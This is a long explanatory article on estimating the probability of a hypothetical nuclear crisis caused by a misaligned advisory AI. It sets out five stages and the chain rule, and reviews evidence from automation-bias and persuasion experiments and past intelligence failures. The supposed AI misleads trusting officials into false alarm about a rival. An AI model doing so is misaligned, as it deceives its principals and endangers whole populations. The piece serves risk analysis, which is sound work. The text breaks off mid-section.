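# How to combine the stage probabilities of an AI-manufactured nuclear crisis

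## The five stages and the arithmetic of a chain

An AI-manufactured nuclear crisis is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises a government turns ordinary peacetime relations between two nuclear-armed states into a confrontation where leaders consider using nuclear weapons. This advisory AI informs or advises officials but has no authority to launch or order anything. It is also misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and in this scenario those aims lead it towards a crisis.

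No AI-manufactured nuclear crisis has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. Nuclear crises of any kind are rare and, as Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, have left little data. An estimator can instead split the path to the crisis into stages, judge how likely each stage is, and combine those probabilities into one. The result depends heavily on exactly what each stage's probability means.

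### Where the worry about AI advisers comes from

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Each had 15 to 19 participants, including nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on the discussions to work through two cases. The first is the tracking of mobile missile launchers, and the second is an AI that advises leaders on escalation but is not connected to the launchers.

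Geist and Lohn start their reasoning about the adviser from the fact that computer programs, simulations and data analysis already inform human decisions. They thought that by 2040 an AI might play parts of a military wargame better than any person. Commanders who had seen this would probably treat its suggestions as at least as good as those of human advisers, even though a wargame is far simpler than a nuclear confrontation. Geist and Lohn called this "potentially unjustified trust". The participants disagreed about whether it would develop. Some were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with the idea, and the split seemed to be generational. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) argues more generally, for a wider readership, that AI could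 make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

The workshops serve as historical background and give the scenario only limited support. The experts feared an adviser that makes mistakes, or one that an adversary has hacked, fed false training data or tricked with misleading inputs. They dismissed malevolent AI as a Hollywood nightmare. Geist and Lohn also allowed that an adviser of proven quality could lower the danger by reducing human error. The misaligned adviser in the scenario, like the adviser the experts discussed, has influence through trusted advice and doesn't control the launchers, but its fault is misalignment rather than error or an adversary's interference.

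Governments' promises have so far focused on the launch decision. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly declared that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in November 2024. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asks the two countries to define "meaningful human control", since otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. But even a strict definition leaves room for an AI that informs the human in control. Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is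 giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that militaries already use such models for decision support, where they shape the discussions of human strategists.

In February 2026, participants in a Washington roundtable listed eight uses of AI in nuclear systems, including advice to the President. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they thought the risks varied greatly, with research and development possibly less risky and decision support possibly a source of extreme risk.

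*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to follow an AI adviser blindly on the gravest decision of their lives. That may well be right about the decision to launch, but the scenario, at least at first, only requires officials to rely on an AI for routine peacetime judgements about a rival. A reader who accepts the objection can still use the scheme by assigning a low probability to the stage it concerns.

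### What counts as success at each stage

The scenario has five stages. Each needs a definition precise enough that an observer could tell afterwards whether the stage had succeeded. The formula further on uses the letters.

1. Trust (T). Officials come to rely on the AI's judgement. The stage succeeds if senior officials regularly act on its assessments of a foreign rival without first getting confirmation from an independent source.
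2. Assessment (A). The government grows more alarmed about the rival than the evidence warrants. Success means that the leadership adopts, as its working view, the belief that the rival is preparing hostile action, and would not have done so without the AI's advice.
3. Trigger (G). A particular incident gives the leadership an occasion to act on its alarm. The stage succeeds if the leaders make a threatening move on account of the incident, whether or not the AI had any part in causing it.
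4. Response (R). The rival reacts to that move. It counts as success if the rival answers with a military step of its own, and as failure if the rival waits, asks for an explanation or backs away.
5. Compression (D, for decision). The time for deciding shrinks. Success means that leaders of at least one of the two states weigh nuclear use while believing that they must decide before they can properly check what they have heard.

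Several of these steps match dangers that arms-control specialists already describe, usually without involving a misaligned AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September 2026 editorial from the Arms Control Association, lists automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement), distortion of the information that leaders use, and the loss of time for human judgement. These correspond roughly to the trust, assessment and compression steps.

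Compression is a separate stage because a confrontation that unfolds slowly may cool. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that delay in responding to an escalation can be de-escalatory, since diplomacy through human channels moves more slowly and with more restraint. Two states can therefore pass through the first four stages, exchange threatening moves for weeks, and never reach a nuclear crisis.

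The definitions also need a time period. A suitable incident is much more likely to occur in ten years than in ten days, so a probability for the trigger stage means little unless the estimator states how long the AI serves. The running example below covers one system's entire time as an adviser, without specifying the number of years.

### The target event and what lies on either side of it

The estimator wants the probability of the target event, which here is a nuclear crisis that an advisory AI brings about starting from peacetime. A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which leaders of a nuclear-armed state consider using nuclear weapons under time pressure. If all five stages succeed, the target event has happened.

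Nuclear use is a further event, and nuclear war is another after that. Geist and Lohn cite Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s as crises in which leaders came under immense pressure not to back down, and neither ended in a nuclear attack. No state has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy since 1945. If a state did use a single weapon, a full exchange need not follow. Even a full exchange is different from human extinction, though discussions of AI risk often conflate the two. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team considered an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads and judged that some people would most likely survive.

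There are missing factors at the near end of the chain as well. The five probabilities take for granted that a misaligned AI already holds an advisory post and sets out on this path. Vermeer's team made a similar choice when it asked only whether an AI could succeed in exterminating humanity and left aside whether it would try. The choice is legitimate, but it makes the answer conditional. If M stands for the event that a misaligned AI is in such a post and makes the attempt, then the probability of a nuclear war by way of this scenario is

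P(M) × P(crisis | M) × P(use | M, crisis) × P(war | M, crisis, use)

where the upright bar means "given that". The five stages supply only the second factor. Anyone who quotes their product as "the risk of nuclear war from AI" has silently set the other three factors to 1. That would be a serious overstatement. It is also possible to err the other way and to treat the small number for a crisis as if it had already allowed for the chance that no misaligned AI ever gets the job.

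### Stand-alone and conditional probabilities

An estimator can judge the probability of any stage in two ways. A stand-alone probability is the chance that the stage would succeed if attempted, judged without knowing how the other stages went. For the response stage, this is the chance that the rival would answer a threatening move with a military step. A conditional probability is the chance that the stage succeeds given that every earlier stage has succeeded. In the same example, this is the chance of a military answer given that officials already trust the AI, and that the leadership already believes an attack is coming and has made its move because of some incident.

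An event's conditional probability can differ from its stand-alone probability. The chance that the second card from a shuffled pack is an ace is 4 in 52 if you have not seen the first card, but 3 in 51 if you know the first was an ace, because one ace has gone. The chance of drawing two aces in a row is therefore 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. Multiplying the two stand-alone chances gives 1 in 169, which is wrong. It would be right if the dealer put the first card back and reshuffled before the second draw, because the draws would then be independent. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged; in symbols, P(A|T) = P(A).

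For the five stages the general formula is the chain rule:

P(all five) = P(T) · P(A|T) · P(G|T,A) · P(R|T,A,G) · P(D|T,A,G,R)

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of A given T is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of T. So P(T) multiplied by P(A|T) gives the probability of T and A together. We can then treat that pair as one event and add the trigger in the same way, then the response, then the compression. If we write every conditional probability as a fraction, each denominator cancels against the numerator before it, leaving only the probability of all five together.

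This derivation does not assume that the stages are independent. The chain rule is a theorem that holds for any five events, provided the earlier ones have a nonzero probability of occurring together. It also holds in any order, so an estimator could begin with compression and work backwards. People prefer chronological order because it is easier to imagine what comes next than to reason from a late stage to an early one.

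Someone who thinks the final figure is badly wrong has to dispute the inputs or the choice of stages, not the multiplication. The inputs could be misjudged, or they could be stand-alone probabilities where conditional ones are needed. The stages would be badly chosen if, for example, compression only required leaders to have less time than usual. All five stages could then succeed without anyone thinking about nuclear weapons, and the product, though correctly calculated, would be the probability of something other than the target event.

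### A starting figure

Suppose an estimator gives the stages stand-alone probabilities of 0.5 for trust, 0.3 for assessment, 0.4 for trigger, 0.3 for response and 0.2 for compression. These numbers are not based on any study and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic. If the stages are independent, each conditional probability equals the stand-alone one, so the estimator can multiply the five numbers directly. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens to 10,000 imaginary cases that each start with a misaligned AI in an advisory post.

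| Stage | Stand-alone probability (illustrative) | Product so far | Cases still in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Assessment | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| Trigger | 0.4 | 0.06 | 600 |
| Response | 0.3 | 0.018 | 180 |
| Compression | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 36 |

The result is 0.0036, or 0.36%, about one chance in 280. Because the five numbers are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result. A sceptic who thinks leaders will hardly ever rely on an AI might use 0.05 for trust instead of 0.5, which would lower the result to 0.036%.

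Many readers will find 0.36% reassuringly small, given that no single stage seemed far-fetched. Whether they should be reassured depends on three questions. The first is whether the stages are correlated. If success at one changes the chance of success at another, the stand-alone probabilities are the wrong ones to multiply. The second is whether the number of stages matters in itself. Critics who speak of a "multiple-stage fallacy" claim that it does, and that an outcome can be made to look improbable by cutting it into many steps and giving each a middling probability. The third is whether an advisory AI could cause the same crisis by a route that skips or replaces one of the five stages, in which case 0.36% would cover only part of the probability.

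## Evidence on the first two stages: gaining trust and shifting assessments

Trust is the first stage in the chain, so its stand-alone and conditional probabilities are the same. For the assessment stage, the chain rule uses P(A|T), the probability that a government becomes wrongly alarmed given that senior officials already act on the AI's assessments without checking them elsewhere. The research discussed here does not measure this directly. Some of it counts who has access to AI tools, and some tests how people treat advice from a machine they have never used before. An estimator has to judge how relevant each kind of result is to P(A|T).

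### How far governments already use AI for advice

The clearest official statement comes from the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In its AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, starting with campaign planning. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models at all classification levels. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also orders the department to measure how much staff use each system and how much it helps, and each system's continued funding will depend largely on the results.

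Hegseth adds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, and he may have meant agreement between offices rather than the aims of an AI system. Either way, the order gives managers a reason to adopt first and check later, which should raise the probability of trust. Replacing models rapidly could lower that probability, since no model would be in use long enough to build a track record. But officials may well carry their trust over from one version to the next, as most people do with software.

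Access is weak evidence of reliance. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that GenAI.mil launched the month before the strategy, and the three million people are its intended users. Using it to draft a leave roster contributes nothing to the trust stage.

Actual use is better documented in targeting. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. With it, twenty people in one US Army corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. This shows that senior officers will act on machine-processed information when lives are at stake.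 But the assessment stage concerns a rival government's intentions, which an analyst cannot observe directly as they can a target.

Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026) comes closer to the scenario. They point out that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis firm, and Amazon's cloud business to supply its models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised that they would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses". Erskine and Miller think a more direct role is "imminent and inevitable", but this forecast rests partly on vendors' promises. The evidence of indirect use is firmer, and indirect use also matters a good deal.

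### Experiments on following wrong advice

Automation bias has an opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that automation bias has already led to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. These cases show that the bias exists, but we need experiments to judge how common it is among people with security training, and there are few.

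In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

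In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages count all the AI-advised trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. An estimator needs the rate for trials in which the AI was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues restricted the analysis to those trials and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the predicted rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, about twice the original percentage for each group.

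The opposite error was far more common. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, although some may have done so because they were sure of their first answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An AI that had given sound advice for years would have a reputation for reliability, so an experiment with an unfamiliar adviser probably understates how far officials would rely on it.

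The cadets' results may not apply to other people. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". They are also decades younger than most senior officials. An earlier study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that automation bias is strongest in people who know a little about AI and weaker in those who know a lot. If so, it matters how much senior officials know about AI.

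A second study used a more realistic task. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI system that recommends targets on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

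People may behave differently when nobody is studying them. A reader raised this doubt in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, and quoted the paper's mention of reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators were following a rule, which can produce as much reliance on the system as a bias can. An estimator should therefore ask about procedures as well as psychology, because a government that requires a second source will be harder to mislead than one that merely employs sceptical people.

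Each of these percentages is a rate per judgement, not a probability for the trust stage, which succeeds if reliance becomes regular at some time during the AI's service. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that officials had a 4% chance of accepting any one false warning, and that an adviser gave 20 of them. If the occasions were independent, the chance that officials accepted at least one would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. But they would not be independent, because officials who caught one false warning would doubt the next and might stop using the system. A low rate in the laboratory is therefore compatible with either a high or a low probability over several years, depending on how often officials find out that they have received bad advice.

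### Whose trust the chain needs

The most direct argument for a low probability is the AI Frontiers objection that self-confident leaders will neither delegate nuclear decisions to an AI nor defer to its advice. The commentary also gives technical and legal grounds. An AI would have to withstand opponents who feed it manipulated data, which has proved very hard to achieve, and it would have no past nuclear war to learn from. US defence legislation for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. But the commentary's main argument is political. Leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". In China, the authority to launch belongs to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who does not want to share it.

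Specialists agree with much of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96% of them said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That question was about what should happen. The respondents were less confident in the people in charge, and in their written answers they complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials".

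Most of these arguments concern the launch decision, but in peacetime a leader often has no prior judgement for the advice to contradict. A president does not know independently why a rival has moved a missile brigade or cancelled its officers' leave. The president forms a view from briefings, and the people who write them form theirs from the output of whatever tools they use.

The trust stage can be met without senior officials consulting the AI themselves, or even knowing that it contributed. A minister who would never ask a chatbot about Russia can meet the condition by trusting a briefer who does. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay expects advanced AI to take roughly this form, with many specialised models working like an enlarged national security staff. He thinks this would probably increase stability, because the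 models could explore far more scenarios than people can. It would also give the models influence over leaders who never deal with them directly.

The analysts' trust is not enough for this stage to succeed. An assessment normally goes through several people before it reaches a minister, and another agency may have its own sources and disagree. If officials routinely wait for that second opinion, the stage fails even if the analysts trust the AI. The second opinion is less valuable if the other agency has consulted the same model, since the two assessments would then share errors. An estimator could therefore estimate two probabilities: that analysts rely on the AI, and that, if they do, their work reaches senior officials without an independent check. The AI Frontiers objection barely applies to the first probability. It is stronger at the assessment stage, where the leadership itself must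 adopt the alarmed view and a self-confident leader may refuse.

The commentary's author also accepts part of the case for the assessment stage. The commentary lists misperception and miscalculation among the ways AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, and mentions that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have already reacted to AI-generated images.

### Can an AI change an expert's mind?

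An AI that officials trust would still have to change the government's view of its rival. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted ratings relative to the control group, and how much larger the AI's shift was.

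| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had prepared for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, the AI also raised more money for a charity than canvassers from a fundraising firm did. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, because it did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate statements in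 a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

These results are impressive, but British survey participants differ considerably from an intelligence service. Nobody argued the other side in the experiments, whereas an intelligence analyst has satellite images, intercepted messages, reports from agents and colleagues eager to find mistakes. The participants also gave opinions about policy, which no later event could show to be mistaken, while a prediction that a rival will mobilise next month can be publicly proved wrong. Expertise might also protect analysts, but the experiments give only modest support for that. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, and even the better-informed were not specialists.

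The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A government's view of a rival has to last longer than a survey session. But an advisory AI would be in contact with its users every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

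The experiments also did not measure P(A|T), the probability the chain needs. They measured an average shift in opinion, and a shift of 13 points does not mean a 13% chance that a person adopts a new belief. The participants were talking to an unfamiliar AI and had no history of relying on its judgement, so the experiments come closer to measuring the assessment stage on its own. An experiment to measure P(A|T) would give trained analysts an AI with a long and good record, let it make a serious error, and see whether they corrected the error using other sources.

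### Two mistaken threat assessments

Governments have misjudged rivals without help from AI, and two well-documented cases show how people can fail to correct an error even when they have the means.

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, started Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Moscow sent its stations abroad lists of things to watch for, such as lights burning late in ministries and unusual blood drives. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, officers who did not believe in an attack reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. The KGB also used a crude machine adviser, a computer model that scored Soviet strength against a fixed American value of 100. In November 1983 NATO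 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

Historians still disagree about how seriously the Soviet leadership took the danger. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board treated the fear as probably genuine. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the leadership never expected an attack during the exercise. So even with decades of hindsight and some open archives, it is still uncertain whether the assessment stage, as defined here, succeeded.

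The flaw in RYAN itself is easier to identify. Dozens of reports looked like independent confirmation, but they all stemmed from the same instructions. Reports of nothing unusual counted for little. Stations free to report their doubts could have weakened the alarm, and so could a source with a direct view of NATO's plans. The Soviet bloc had such a source in Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who later claimed to have reported that NATO was not preparing for war.

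In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly assessed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Much of the case on biological weapons depended on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. Germany was handling him, and American analysts had little chance to test his story in person. He later admitted inventing it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that analysts had also "layered" their judgements, building new assessments on older ones without carrying forward the uncertainty, which amounts to treating an earlier probability in the chain rule as 1.

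Unlike the Soviet analysts, some American analysts dissented openly on the record. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept the nuclear claim, and specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began within two weeks. Better access to the defector might have stopped the error early on, and giving the inspectors more time might still have stopped it later.

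The Iraq war is a reason to be cautious about treating rival sources as a reliable safeguard. Those sources were right on important points and reached the government, which went to war anyway. AI Frontiers also cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in each weapon, so errors of this kind are evidently not flukes.

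Even so, these cases are weaker support for a high probability than they first appear. People remember them because they went wrong, and nobody has counted the false alarms that intelligence staffs quietly corrected. The Iraq assessment was more about whether Iraq had weapons than whether it was preparing to attack. And in both cases the leaders were already inclined to believe the worst. The assessment stage succeeds only if the leadership would not have adopted the alarmed view without the AI's advice. A suspicious government is easier to alarm, but it is also more likely to become alarmed without the AI. The historical record is therefore better evidence of how likely a mistaken alarm is from any cause than of how likely an adviser is to create one.

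### High, middling or low

The evidence on trust supports a high probability that the staffs who brief senior officials will use AI in their assessments, at least in the United States, where the defence department has ordered rapid adoption and intelligence agencies already use such tools. But this stage requires reliance on AI without an outside check, and a middling probability fits that better. Pressure for speed and the effect of a good record raise the probability, while the reluctance of the Israeli personnel, the cadets' low error rate and competing agencies lower it. A rule requiring a second source, with evidence that officials obey it, would support a low figure better than the self-confidence of presidents does.

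The stand-alone probability of shifting assessments looks low, because an AI that had not yet won any special trust would have to overcome rival sources, and its persuasive effect on ordinary people mostly wears off within months. The conditional probability should be higher, partly because of how the stages are defined. If the trust stage has succeeded, officials have stopped waiting for independent confirmation, which is the safeguard that made the stand-alone probability low. Rival sources may still exist, as they did in Washington in 2002, but they matter only if somebody consults them. This suggests a middling value for P(A|T), and nothing published so far would justify a high one. The estimate is more uncertain than the one for trust because it rests on an inference from the definitions and a few historical failures rather than on any experiment.

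## Evidence on the last three stages: trigger, response and compressed decisions

Once a government wrongly believes that a rival is preparing to attack, the rest of the chain depends less on the AI. Triggers, military replies and rushed decisions have all happened without AI, so an estimator can use the historical record. But to apply the chain rule, the estimator needs probabilities that assume a trusted AI has already alarmed the government, and the record mostly covers governments that no adviser had misled in this way.

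### How often a trigger comes along

The trigger stage needs an incident and a government that makes a threatening move because of it. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* dataset covers similar events, in which one state explicitly directs the threat, display or use of force short of war at another. A separate tally of militarised confrontations from 1816 to 2014 gives 62 confrontation-years for India and Pakistan, 61 for the United States and Russia, 51 for the United States and China, and 47 for Russia and China. All four pairs are among the ten with the highest totals.

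These totals show that the states clash often, but not how often they clash as nuclear powers. India and Pakistan both carried out nuclear tests in 1998, so most of their total comes from before both were openly nuclear powers, and the Russian totals go back to the tsars. A pair of states can also apparently add more than one confrontation-year in a single calendar year, since Israel and Syria have 75 and Israel had existed in only 67 calendar years by the end of 2014.

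Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) is closer to what an estimator needs. It lists 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, or about one every three years across all pairs. But it includes only crises in which leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised danger of fighting. The trigger stage requires much less, so the list leaves out many events that would count as triggers.

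Some possible triggers happen by accident. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air-defence centre in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm system sounded the klaxon for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills, and the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that they believed a nuclear war was starting.

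Governments also create ambiguous incidents on purpose. The Stimson Center describes how states have raised their nuclear alert levels or moved nuclear-capable units forward to pressure a rival, and how India and Pakistan have both tested missiles for political effect during crises. From 2014 to 2019, Global Zero's *Military Incidents Project* gathered reports of incidents in four nuclear flashpoints. The group considers misinterpretation to be an important and often overlooked source of nuclear risk between countries that communicate little.

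A government may still decide not to act. In November 2008 gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not respond militarily. Shivshankar Menon, India's foreign secretary at the time, had argued for visible retaliation, but in his book *Choices* (2016) he concluded that restraint had been right, partly because an Indian attack would have united Pakistan behind its army.

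India in 2008 did not think Pakistan was about to invade, whereas the conditional probability P(G|T,A) concerns a government that already expects hostile action. Over several years, such a government would face many incidents and need to act on only one. A high value seems reasonable for India and Pakistan, whose forces face each other every day. It should be lower for states whose forces seldom meet, or where the false alarm is likely to fade before anything happens. These values include incidents that the AI had no part in, but not crises that need no AI at any stage.

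### When a rival hits back

Any military reply is enough for the response stage, and leaders who avoid nuclear weapons may still make one. No confrontation between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use, which people often cite as evidence of restraint, but this record doesn't show that leaders would refrain from a conventional reply.

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His military chiefs wanted air strikes and an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade. Soviet ships carrying arms turned back, but work on the missile sites continued, and on 27 October a Soviet unit in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the responsible battery if this happened, but he held off. The next day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return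 for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders showed restraint, but only after the Soviet side had used force and leaders had begun to weigh nuclear war under time pressure. If an AI had started this crisis, the last three stages would all have succeeded.

The 1999 Kargil conflict also passed the response stage. Pakistani troops had occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and India fought for about two months to retake them. India used aircraft and heavy artillery but forbade its forces to cross the line. That kept the war local and won India sympathy abroad. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Bill Clinton on 4 July.

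The fighting of May 2025 was shorter and covered a wider area. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites it described as terrorist camps, and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides then used drones, artillery and missiles. By 10 May India was striking Pakistani air bases. The two countries agreed a ceasefire that day, but still disagree about how much American mediation contributed to it.

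The table adds other well-known episodes between India and Pakistan, including two in which the side on the receiving end did little.

| Episode | Hostile or threatening act | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side | India fought to retake them |
| After the attack on India's parliament, 2001–02 | India mobilised hundreds of thousands of troops | Pakistan mobilised as well |
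| After the Uri attack, 2016 | India announced raids across the Line of Control | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
| After the Pulwama attack, 2019 | Indian aircraft bombed a site at Balakot | Pakistan struck by air the next day |
| Stray missile, 2022 | India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan | Pakistan protested and asked for a joint inquiry |
| After the Pahalgam attack, 2025 | India fired missiles at nine sites | Pakistan fought back for four days |

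Governments responded militarily in four of the six episodes. In 2016 Pakistan's denial removed the need to retaliate. In 2022 the missile carried no warhead and no others followed, so Pakistani authorities had time to ask what had happened. Governments found restraint easiest when the act did little damage and they could let it pass without looking weak.

The six famous cases are not a representative sample. The tally for 1816 to 2014 is broader, with about 8,400 entries, each recording the most forceful thing one state did to another in a given year of confrontation. In 1,871 of them, the state took no militarised action. A confrontation requires at least one side to act, so one side may have held back in as many as 44% of the confrontation-years. However, most of those states had no nuclear weapons, and a minor border violation is easier to ignore than an air strike.

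Scholars disagree about the effect of nuclear weapons on this choice. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) note that some think nuclear use is so unlikely that nuclear-armed states can enter a crisis with little fear of it, while others see grave danger. Researchers must also choose which cases to examine and allow for selection effects, since a provocation that the target ignores may never become known as a crisis. The "stability-instability paradox" is the idea that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war but increase conventional conflict between the states that have them. If it is true, a rival may feel safe enough to strike back, but Bailo and Goldsmith argue that existing tests of the idea lack clearly relevant cases for comparison.

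In the scenario, the rival also knows that it wasn't preparing an attack, so the threatening move will seem unprovoked. The rival might suspect a mistake and ask for an explanation, or it might conclude that the other side is looking for an excuse for war. The first reaction would be more likely if the two sides could communicate. A high probability of response would be reasonable if the move is an actual attack, and a middling one if it is a mobilisation or an alert. The running example's illustrative 0.3 would be too low for an attack.

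### Simulated crises with AI leaders

Researchers can run simulated crises repeatedly, unlike historical ones, and some have given the leaders' roles to AI language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave these roles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

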